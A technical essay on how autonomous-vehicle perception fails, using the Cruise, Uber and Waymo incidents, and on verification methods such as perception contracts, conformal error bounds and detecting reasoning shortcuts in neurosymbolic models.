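In the Cruise accident of 2 October 2023, the perception software had been correctly tracking the woman as a pedestrian for over half a minute when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted version of Exponent's report with California regulators. To avoid her, the robotaxi would have had to start braking as she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact, but it started only 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

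Earlier, however, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that pointed to a possible collision between them. The planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether one might knock the other into it.

The worst error came after the impact. To decide how to respond, the software used the object's last tracked position to estimate which side of the car had hit something. Just before contact, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, and the software concluded that the impact was on the side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's position as a valid stopping place.

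The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then drove about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction.

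Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification made no difference to this second part of the accident. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, which is a sensible precaution. It had the wrong location for her. The harmful movement also came from a safety function, since pulling over is meant to take a damaged car out of traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of measure failure management, and their example is a failed train that comes to a halt. Halting would have been safer here. In a collision in Santa Monica that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car that struck a student stopped in its lane almost immediately. It moved to the kerb only later, after a remote agent had called the emergency services and given it directions. (The student reported minor injuries.)

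### The school bus in Austin

In a 2026 case, a person gave a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January, the car approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

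It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car in Austin first acted correctly, but then started moving because one wrong word from a remote agent gave it a false value for the concept. A hazard analysis should therefore include the remote agent in its diagram as a source of perception and apply the same guidewords to the agent's answers, which can be absent, wrong or late.

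Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behave around school buses. It issued a recall in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). In November 2026, the US car-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If the update changed only how the software interprets a bus, it could not have prevented the Austin incident, because the car had stopped correctly without help.

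### Failure types by location

The table below sorts these failures by where they arise, using the three cases and the driving example. A single accident can fall under several rows, as the Uber crash did.

| Location | Symptom | What a log would show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A person is hidden or only partly visible, like the woman in front of the Cruise car | Few or no measurements where another sensor shows someone | Different types of sensor with overlapping views; lower speed where the view is poor |
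| Concept extraction | The label is wrong or keeps changing, as in Tempe | Clear sensor data with a wrong or unstable class | More varied training data; caution around objects of uncertain class |
| Fusion | A tracked object loses its speed or reappears as a new one | An empty history at a position where an object already was | Keep positions when the class or the sensor changes |
| Interface | One part uses a value in a way that the part supplying it did not allow for, as in the five-image example | Each part within its specification, but information missing or misused between them | An agreed contract for meaning, timing and uncertainty |
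| Rules | The car acts wrongly on correct concepts, such as ignoring a cyclist because no rule mentions one | Correct concepts followed by a wrong conclusion | Correct the rule and recheck the whole set |
| Planning | The car expects the wrong movement or overlooks a possible one, such as a person thrown from the next lane | Correct positions with a predicted path that later positions contradict | Plan for several possible movements, including unlikely dangerous ones |
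| Guard | A protective function stays silent, acts late or does harm | A recognised hazard with no braking, or a guard that someone has switched off | An independent backup that can brake by itself |

The Austin incident fits the interface row best, although a human supplied the wrong value. A log would show the question, the answer and the car setting off, and engineers would then have to ask why one unconfirmed answer was enough to let the car move.

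### What the recorded concepts made traceable

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in such detail because Uber's software recorded explicit classes and predicted paths. If the car had run on one large network, investigators could have seen from the video and the car's movements that it failed to brake, but they would have had trouble finding out that it had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and repeatedly discarded her tracking history. In San Francisco, Exponent went through the recorded data frame by frame and traced the dragging to a collision classified as a "side impact" and a mislabelled lane edge. Engineers can look up both values and correct the components that produced them.

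The records contain much less information about the neural networks themselves. Uber's log gives the label "vehicle" but no reason for it, and the NTSB's explanations are hard to reconcile. The NTSB says in one part of its report that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, but in another that the software could identify pedestrians and only lacked a goal for those who crossed in such places. A log would be even less useful for detecting a reasoning shortcut, because the decisions are correct and there is no accident to investigate.

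Explicit concepts did not prevent any of these failures, and they contributed to the one in Tempe. Uber's software lost the woman's tracking history because it had tied that history to the object class it assigned her. A tracker that used only positions would not have discarded the history for that reason.

The log also records that the software changed its classification of an object near the car's path several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. These changes were good evidence that the classification was unreliable, and a simple check for them at the time could have slowed the car. Uber's software recorded the changes but kept the car moving at almost 45 mph.

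## What perception must tell the reasoning module

Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman in Tempe, but each label alone looked as certain as any other. A bare label also leaves out the object's position, the possible error in that position and the time the sensors detected the object. A planner needs all of this to decide when to brake, and can get it only from the perception software.

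### What a message should contain

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list what the interface between neural perception and symbolic reasoning should define. Applied to a person in the road, their list might look like this:

| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Pedestrian" means anyone outside a vehicle, including someone pushing a bicycle | The extractor and the rules use the word for different people |
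| Units | Metres | The planner reads 30 feet as 30 metres |
| Position | 30 metres ahead of the front bumper, in the car's own lane | The lidar measures from the roof, two metres behind the bumper |
| Time | Measured 0.1 seconds ago, valid for another 0.2 seconds | The planner reacts to where the person used to be |
| Uncertainty | Probability of "pedestrian" 0.51, distance correct to within 2 metres | The planner treats a guess as a fact |
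| Source | Front camera and lidar, with the software version | Two reports from one camera count as independent confirmation |
| Unknown | "Object present, class unknown" or "left camera blocked" | The planner takes missing data for an empty road |

The last row matters because a low probability is ambiguous. An extractor might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 because the road is clearly empty, or because mud covers the lens. Zheng and colleagues want the component to report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever observations are missing or inconsistent, the uncertainty is too large, or the conditions it was designed for no longer hold. The planner also has to respond sensibly to that report, unlike Uber's software, which treated every "other" object as stationary.

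### What a threshold throws away

Software often turns a probability into a plain "true" or "false" before the rules use it. With a threshold of 0.5, values of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true".

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose hitting a person is a thousand times worse than stopping for nothing, and the probability of a person in the road is p. The expected harm is 1,000p from driving on and 1 − p from stopping, so the car should stop whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If a lorry is close behind, stopping is riskier and the threshold should be higher. The planner has information about the lorry, but it can't apply a different threshold once the extractor has reduced the probability to "false".

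A threshold also prevents the planner from combining weak evidence. If two shapes by the kerb each have a 0.4 probability of being a person about to cross, any threshold above 0.4 marks both as "false". But if the two are independent, the probability that at least one person is about to cross is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

The alternative is to write rules that accept probabilities. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a drone. Its example program has three rules: stay off red areas, keep a minimum distance from yellow ones, and fly slowly over green ones. For one point on the map, the program gives a 20 percent chance of being over red and describes the distance and speed as bell curves. A threshold of 0.5 would have marked that point as clear of red. The probability of obeying all three rules there is about 80 percent, and nearly all the doubt comes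 from the red area. The planner weighs this probability against time and energy when it chooses a path. The team demonstrated the method on a miniature quadcopter.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of the scenes where the extractor gives "pedestrian" a value of 0.51, about 51 percent should contain one, but raw neural network outputs often don't match the actual frequencies. Ivanov, Ruchkin and colleagues also note in *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge* that estimation and control software is typically designed for errors that stay within a fixed limit or follow a bell curve, and a network's errors may do neither.

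### A contract for distance

An interface contract divides the work between the two sides. Perception guarantees that its error stays within a bound under stated conditions, and engineers prove that the planner is safe for any error within that bound. This is assume-guarantee reasoning: the planner may assume what perception guarantees. A contract for the distance to an obstacle might read as follows:

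- Perception may assume a dry, lit street, clean and working sensors, and a speed of no more than 30 mph.
- Perception must deliver a reading every 0.1 seconds, never more than 0.1 seconds old. It must report any stationary obstacle in the lane within 40 metres, and give the distance to within 2 metres.
- The planner may assume all of this, and must stop the car before it reaches the obstacle.

The braking margin follows from these numbers. Suppose the planner receives a reading and lets the car drive on. The next reading comes 0.1 seconds later, may take another 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. The car may therefore travel for t = 0.4 seconds at full speed before it starts to slow down. With speed v, braking deceleration a and true distance d at the time of the first reading, the car can still stop if

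d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 30 mph, v is 13.4 metres per second. With firm braking at 7 m/s², the two terms are 5.4 and 12.8 metres, so d must be at least 18.2 metres. The planner doesn't know d. It has a reading, d̂, and a guarantee that d is no smaller than d̂ − ε, where ε is the error bound of 2 metres. It may therefore let the car drive on only if

d̂ ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) + ε = 20.2 metres

and must brake at any lower reading. Every metre of perception error adds a metre to the margin. If low sun increased the error bound to 6 metres, the car would have to brake at 24.2 metres, or slow to about 26 mph to keep the old margin. Someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead is outside this contract altogether, because it covers only obstacles already in the lane. That case would need a further contract, perhaps one about hidden areas and speed.

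Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general form. Let R be a set of safe states in which the system could remain indefinitely if its perception were perfect. For each true state x, the contract specifies a set M(x) of acceptable readings. In the distance example, M(d) is everything from d − 2 to d + 2 metres. Two conditions must hold:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment the contract covers, the actual reading lies in M(x).
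- Correctness: for every state x in R and every reading in M(x), the controller's action takes the system to another state in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the system starts in R, it never leaves R. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the car, without considering the neural network. Conformance is a claim about the network and the world, and researchers have generally had to support it with data. Proofs over pixel values can cover small changes to a given image, but not every street a car might drive down.

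### Getting the bound from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces an error bound with a stated probability. For the distance contract, it would work like this:

1. Collect calibration data, say 999 scenes from separate drives, with the true distance measured by a more accurate instrument.
2. Run the trained network on each scene and record how far its estimate is from the true distance.
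3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 99 percent guarantee, take the 990th error as the bound. If it is 2 metres, then ε is 2 metres.

To see why step 4 works, suppose we add the error from one new scene to the 999 calibration errors, making 1,000. If the new scene is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99 percent chance of being among the 990 smallest. In general, with N calibration errors and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the error whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

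The method can be used without knowing how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally probable. In practice, the new data must resemble the calibration data. A bound calculated from summer afternoons is not guaranteed to hold on a wet December night. The 99 percent is also an average over all scenes, so the bound could fail far more often for people in dark clothing and still meet its target overall.

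The rank formula also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 999 calibration scenes, even using the largest observed error as the bound guarantees only 99.9 percent coverage. A finite bound that fails no more than once in a billion scenes needs at least 999,999,999 calibration scenes. Like failure-free testing, conformal prediction therefore needs a very large number of scenes to support a very low failure rate, as does any method with no other source of confidence.

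### How confidence erodes over a drive

The planner relies on the error staying within its bound at every reading, not just one. Suppose each reading has a 1 percent chance of exceeding that bound. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of ten readings does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 10 percent, which leaves a 90 percent guarantee that all ten stay within it. At ten readings a second, the guarantee drops to this level after one second. After ten seconds the sum reaches 100 percent, and the union bound no longer guarantees anything.

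The true probability may be much better, because errors in consecutive images tend to occur together. The union bound holds however the errors are related, but it doesn't get tighter when they cluster. To guarantee 95 percent over 90 steps with the union bound, engineers would need about 99.94 percent at each step, which requires about 1,800 calibration runs and produces a very wide error bound.

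Another approach is to treat a whole run as one data point and record its largest error. The resulting bound covers the whole run at once, but a single difficult moment makes it wide at every step. Researchers have therefore let the bound vary with time, making it wide only at the steps where errors are usually large. This helps when the difficult moments come at about the same time in every run.

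### Bounds that depend on the state

The research groups of Radoslav Ivanov at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Ivan Ruchkin at the University of Florida tie the bound to the system's state instead. A camera image blurs at high speed, regardless of when the car reaches that speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more complex systems.

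The method divides the possible states into a few regions. For each run, it records the largest perception error in each region, and conformal prediction turns these maximum errors into one bound per region. The union bound then adds failure probabilities over perhaps seven regions instead of the 90 steps used by the step-by-step method. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries to keep the error bounds tight where the system spends most time, especially early in a run, because early uncertainty grows as the run continues.

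A verification tool called Verisig then uses the known physics and the controller to compute a reachable set for each step. This set contains every state the system could be in at that step if all errors stay within their bounds. If no reachable set includes a collision, the system avoids collisions with at least the chosen probability. Smaller sets are better because a set that is too large may include a collision that could never happen.

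The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from a greyscale image. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, using half for calibration and half for testing. The target was 95 percent.

| | State-based bounds, seven regions | Best time-based bounds |
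|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Test runs with all errors within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |

The state-based sets were about 21 percent smaller than the time-based ones but took five times as long to compute, because a set that overlaps two regions must be tracked separately in each. With only two or three regions, the state-based sets were larger than the best time-based ones. The comparison also depends on how well the time-based method is tuned. Waite and colleagues had reported that the largest state-based set measured 0.115, against 0.225 for the largest time-based set. When the later study gave the time-based method more tuning data, its largest set shrank to 0.177.

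The second test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner, with perception from lidar. The gain was small here. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based bounds, and the verified distance from the wall rose from 19.82 to 20.95 centimetres.

These experiments show that an engineer can connect a neural network to a proof about the whole system without analysing the network's weights. The method produced valid bounds on blurred images even though the Mountain Car network had trained on images without blur. However, the calibration runs had the same blur and controller as the test runs, and the controller was given the car's true speed. Waite and colleagues left for later work the harder cases of using calibration data from a different controller and moving from simulation to a real vehicle. A 95 percent guarantee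 over 90 steps also allows a far higher failure rate than is acceptable for high assurance.

### Modelling how often perception is wrong

A contract gives no answer to the question of what happens when perception breaks it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, avoid this by modelling the errors themselves. They run the network on a labelled dataset and count, for each true state s, how often it gives each estimate y. These frequencies, α(s, y), replace the camera and the network in the model. The controller g turns an estimate into a command, the dynamics f turn the state and command into the next state, and the probability of moving from s to s′ is

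P(s → s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) · 1{f(s, g(y)) = s′}

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely the chain is to reach a failure.

The team applied this to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. It classified the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. The researchers calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it started centred and straight. This probability was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A model built from all the images together gave 0.307, about ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for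 darkness. An airport could use the separate figures to restrict the system to daylight, but from the pooled figure it would probably conclude that the system was unusable at any time.

The Markov chain has its own weakness because it draws a new perception error at every step. Suppose an extractor misses pedestrians in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If the extractor misses the same 10 percent of people in every image, perhaps because of their clothing, ten misses in a row occur for one person in ten. Both extractors have the same error frequencies, so the model gives the same results for both unless its state includes clothing or the researchers treat clothing as a separate condition, as they did with light and dark.

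### The local model as an assurance boundary

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed organising the assurance of the whole system around this interface. Their "symbolic world model" is a local model made of explicit objects, relations and events, and they want engineers to treat it as an assurance boundary between learned components and formally checked reasoning. The model's contents would remain open to question.

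Tests, proofs and run-time checks would all refer to the same symbols. For example, a requirement about pedestrians would lead to test scenes with pedestrians, a proof about the planner, and a check during driving, all using the same definition of "pedestrian". Each step that converts information from one form to another would be separately required to preserve what matters, such as uncertainty, position and time. Developers who replaced the extractor might not have to verify the whole car again if they could show that the new one met the same contract.

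This would make updates much easier to assure, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It lists basic open problems, including how uncertainty should combine as it passes through several components and how to show that a symbol faithfully represents the physical world. It also acknowledges that if perception omits a pedestrian or reports a doubtful relation as definite, the reasoning can be formally correct but start from a false description of the world.

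### When a contract fails silently

The main objection to contracts is that the proof doesn't show when its assumptions stop being true. Miao and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated cruise control and lane keeping in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception. With neural perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane.

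The team then added a correction based on a reversed contract. The car has a reading but doesn't know the true state, so a second neural network estimated which true states could have produced the reading, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of them. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased driving time by only 2.8 percent on average. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a similar reversed contract.

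According to the team's theorem, it should have rescued all 45, provided the true state was always among the estimated ones. In the 12 scenarios it failed to rescue, the true state was missing from the estimates at some point. On separate test data, the estimates included the true state 91.2 percent of the time. The researchers found the cause of the failures in logs that contained the true positions, which a car on a real road would not have.

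A car can monitor some of a contract's assumptions by checking its speed, the age of each reading and whether a sensor has stopped responding. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs may detect violations of some others. But suppose a pale trailer blends into the sky and the network reports the nearest obstacle at 35 metres when the trailer is 15 metres away. The message has the right units, a recent time stamp and a stated error of 2 metres, so the planner lets the car drive on.

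## Right decisions reached through wrong concepts

An interface contract can define "pedestrian" as anyone outside a vehicle, but this definition does not change the extractor's weights. If developers train the extractor only on correct decisions, any concept values that lead the rule to the right decision count as correct, regardless of what in the image produced them.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. He distinguished discrimination, which is giving different symbols to different things, from identification, which is giving each thing the symbol people intend for it. Marconato and colleagues explain that, in these terms, a system with a reasoning shortcut discriminates well enough for its task but fails at identification.

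### What training on decisions leaves open

The knowledge K, here the stopping rule, turns the extractor's concept probabilities p(c | x) into p(y | x; K), the probability of the correct decision y for an image x. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average logarithm of that probability over N training images:

L = (1/N) · Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i; K)

Let g be the true concept values in an image, which do not appear in L. If two combinations of concept values lead to the same decision, the extractor can shift probability from one to the other without changing L. A reasoning shortcut is an extractor that achieves the highest possible L even though its concept probabilities differ from the true values. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that further training won't correct a shortcut, because it is already an optimum and the usual training methods have no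 way to leave one.

Marconato and colleagues make shortcuts countable by leaving out the pixels and describing the extractor as a mapping α. For each true combination g, α(g) is the combination that the extractor reports. If β(c) is the decision that the rule derives from c, the mapping fits the training data perfectly when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data

The intended mapping reports every g unchanged, and any other mapping that meets this condition is a shortcut. These mappings are deterministic, so the same true combination always produces the same report. A real network may also mix several of them, using each with some probability.

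### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

For example, a system might use the rule "stop if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present" and train on images that include all four possible scenes (a pedestrian only, a red light only, both, or neither).

| True scene | Correct decision | Reports that produce it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
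| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

A mapping chooses one report for each scene, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 256 possible mappings lead to the right decision in every scene. Only one of the 27 also gets every concept right. The other 26 are shortcuts. One swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another reports "red light only" whenever the car has to stop. More training images would not rule out these shortcuts, because every scene is already in the data, labeled with the correct decision.

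The count grows very quickly as concepts are added, because each group of M concept combinations that lead to the same decision multiplies it by M^M. Adding the "green light" concept, which the rule ignores, gives two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", so the count rises from 27 to 2² × 6⁶, or 186,624.

In the two-concept example, we can add a second task in which the car must decide whether to sound a warning tone, based only on whether a pedestrian is present. The extractor can no longer report a lone red light as a pedestrian, because the tone would sound. A scene with a pedestrian must produce either "pedestrian only" or "both". That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. All four report pedestrians correctly. Three are still shortcuts, but they misreport only the light, and only in scenes with a pedestrian.

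Suppose instead that engineers take an extractor trained on the first task alone and install it in an ambulance. They add a rule that the vehicle may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The ambulance approaches someone crossing the road, and the extractor misclassifies the pedestrian as a red light. The local model contains a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance proceeds under the rule.

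This is common among the 27 mappings. Fifteen send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one scene. Eight more are safe but hold it at a red light when nobody is crossing. Only four make the right decision in every scene, the same four that the warning-tone task does not rule out. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a similar ambulance test with computer-generated traffic scenes.

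A shortcut does no harm while the rule and the kinds of scene stay the same. Marconato and colleagues say it doesn't make a system unusable if users need only accurate decisions. The risk comes from later changes. For instance, if engineers add "stop sign" as a concept and train further, the extractor may learn to treat stop signs as red lights, a concept it had already learned incorrectly.

### Four conditions that decide the count

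Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the knowledge, the training data, the range of mappings the extractor can learn, and the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise. Changing any one of them changes the count in the driving example:

| Training setup | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Original: one rule, all four scenes | 27 |
| Data: no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 |
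| Knowledge: second task about pedestrians | 4 |
| Loss: penalty for giving different scenes the same report | 6 |
| Extractor: separate networks for the light and the road | 1 |

The knowledge matters because it maps four scenes to only two decisions, so the decision alone cannot identify the scene. If the system instead had to output 2 × red light + pedestrian, each scene would produce a different number and no shortcut would give the correct output for all four. Safety rules usually fall far short of this because they are designed to prescribe the same response to many hazards.

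Gaps in the training data allow more mappings. If no image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor may report anything for that scene, which raises the count to 36. In nine of those mappings, the extractor reports "neither" for that scene, so the car drives on.

The last row assumes that one network receives only the part of the image showing the traffic light and another only the part showing the road. The first network must report a red light when the light is red and there are no pedestrians, and must not report one when the scene is clear. The same reasoning applies to the second network and pedestrians, so only the correct mapping remains. Isolating the right part of each image is difficult. Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn boxes around objects are seldom available and that detection software introduces its own errors.

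One way to change the loss is to require another network to rebuild the image from the concepts, which it can't do if the extractor outputs the same concepts for two different scenes. The six mappings that remain only shuffle the three "stop" scenes, but one of them swaps pedestrians and red lights. Rebuilding a full street image from a few concepts is also very hard.

A badly chosen loss can make things worse. If training only penalises violations of "if there is a pedestrian, stop", the network can avoid every penalty by never reporting a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats satisfying a rule trivially in this way as a separate problem from giving concepts the wrong meaning.

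For some tasks, training on answers alone teaches the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a result by Wang and colleagues for systems that read each of k inputs with the same network, such as two handwritten digits that the system must add. If each digit gives a different answer when repeated k times (0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on), reducing the error rate on the answers also reduces the bound on the error rate for the digits. But this bound is proportional to the k-th root of the answer error rate. With two digits, an answer error rate of one in a million guarantees only that the digit error rate is at most on the order of one in a thousand.

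### Measured concepts and decisions

Comparing the two kinds of accuracy requires data with labels for both. BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, has labels for four driving actions (forward, stop, left and right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues used it alongside three simpler tasks in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave DeepProbLog the correct rules but trained it only on the answers. The scores are F1, which reaches 1 when a system makes no false reports and misses nothing.

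| Task | Decision score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Say whether the sum is odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Classify scenes of simple objects | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Choose driving actions (BDD-OIA) | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same kind of images and differ only in the question. Addition has no shortcuts in this setup, and the system learned the digits. The odd-or-even question requires only the parity of each digit, and the system answered it almost perfectly without learning to tell the digits apart.

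The driving result is harder to interpret because many of the decisions were also wrong, so ordinary perception errors must account for part of the low concept score. The "collapse" score of 0.88 is more direct evidence of a shortcut. It means that roughly 88 percent of the concept combinations never appeared in the network's output. Swapped concept names do not explain the low concept score either, since the researchers paired each learned concept with its best-matching label before scoring.

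They also studied systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts, which matters for any car whose domain model is machine-learned. Such a system can learn wrong concepts and wrong rules that together still fit the data. The odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4 has 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system has to learn it.

In one experiment, the training data contained every pairing of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system can fit these data by coding odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracting the second value from the first. For the missing pairing this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Without labels for concepts or rules, the trained system's decision score fell from 0.99 on familiar pairings to 0.01 on the missing one. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing pairing to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only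 when the researchers also trained the rule on true concepts paired with correct answers.

The paper's main theorem is that if no deterministic shortcut fits the data, every system that fits the data as well as possible has learned the intended concepts and rules, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the concepts. Engineers therefore don't have to rule out the endless mixtures of shortcuts separately. The theorem assumes that the reasoning part can't gain confidence by hedging between concepts that imply different decisions, which holds for most of the systems tested. It also assumes that the true concepts determine the decision and that the image always determines the concepts, which is false when a person is hidden behind a parked van.

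### Checking whether the rules fix the meanings

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, since the number of shortcuts depends only on the rules, the concepts and the scenes in the data. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat this as a problem of counting the ways to assign concept names to the network's outputs without violating a constraint.

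In one example, a network has four outputs, one for each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and fourth outputs must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. If each digit can appear only once, eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these constraints. Learning that the first output means 0 eliminates six of them, and learning that the second means 1 leaves only the correct one. Two labels are enough here, but in the worst case someone must label every output whose meaning is still ambiguous.

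One quick test for shortcuts is to swap two names and check whether a constraint fails. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap must violate a constraint if there are no shortcuts, but that shortcuts can exist even when every swap does. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require only that each is one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. Every swap violates a constraint, yet the assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them all.

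No simple test is likely to work for every set of rules, because deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment is enough to show that a shortcut exists, but showing that none exists can require searching exponentially many assignments, and no known method avoids this in all cases. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Eliminating them with the fewest extra facts from a given list is NP-hard.

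On eight benchmark tasks, the search took about half a second or less, partly because the researchers stopped it at 10,000 shortcuts. BDD-OIA and its computer-generated counterpart, SDD-OIA, both reached that limit. The researchers then tried an automatic repair that specifies the meaning of one output at a time. This worked on six of the eight tasks, but for BDD-OIA it had to add a fact for each of the 21 outputs because the driving rules contributed so little to their meanings.

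The figure of 10,000 may be too high, because the researchers encoded the driving tasks with only a few artificial examples, and a full training set might rule out more assignments. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) objects that part of their analysis assumes a single set of values shared by all outputs, with as many values as outputs. BDD-OIA instead has twenty independent yes-or-no concepts (the 21st, "road clear", follows from four of the others). On a task with coloured shapes, forcing the data into the required form made 91 percent of the pairs of solutions look unrelated, while all the pairs were related under Xu's corrected definition. Xu does not dispute the published counts under the encoding used to produce them. Those counts show that the driving rules leave a lot undetermined, but they don't measure how much.

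A large number of possible shortcuts also doesn't mean that a network will learn one. Xu trained ten models on each of several digit-arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which a model reached the right answer from wrong digits. All 94 were multiplications with the answer zero, where one digit is 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule to give 7 the role of zero, the errors shifted to 7. The analysis also allowed confusions at twelve other answers, but none appeared. The driving rule resembles multiplication by zero because when a pedestrian is present, the decision is "stop" whatever the light shows, so training on that scene gives the network no information about the light.

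### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People mark the concepts in training images | Prevented shortcuts in digit and simple-object tasks, but not all of them in BDD-OIA |
| More tasks | Correct decisions for every added task | Prevented shortcuts in digit arithmetic; untested on driving |
| Changed rules | Expert time, but no labels | Can remove a particular confusion; no general guarantee |
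| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each concept | Same benchmark results as concept labels, with far fewer labels |
| Uncertainty-aware training | Several extractors, or one more complex model | Leaves shortcuts in place but shows which concepts they affect |

The effects in the table follow Marconato and colleagues' review. Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong on the others. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, too many to label them all. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they still misidentify some basic concepts. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) used SDD-OIA to test a hybrid built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the hybrid's concepts, its decisions also became less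 accurate.

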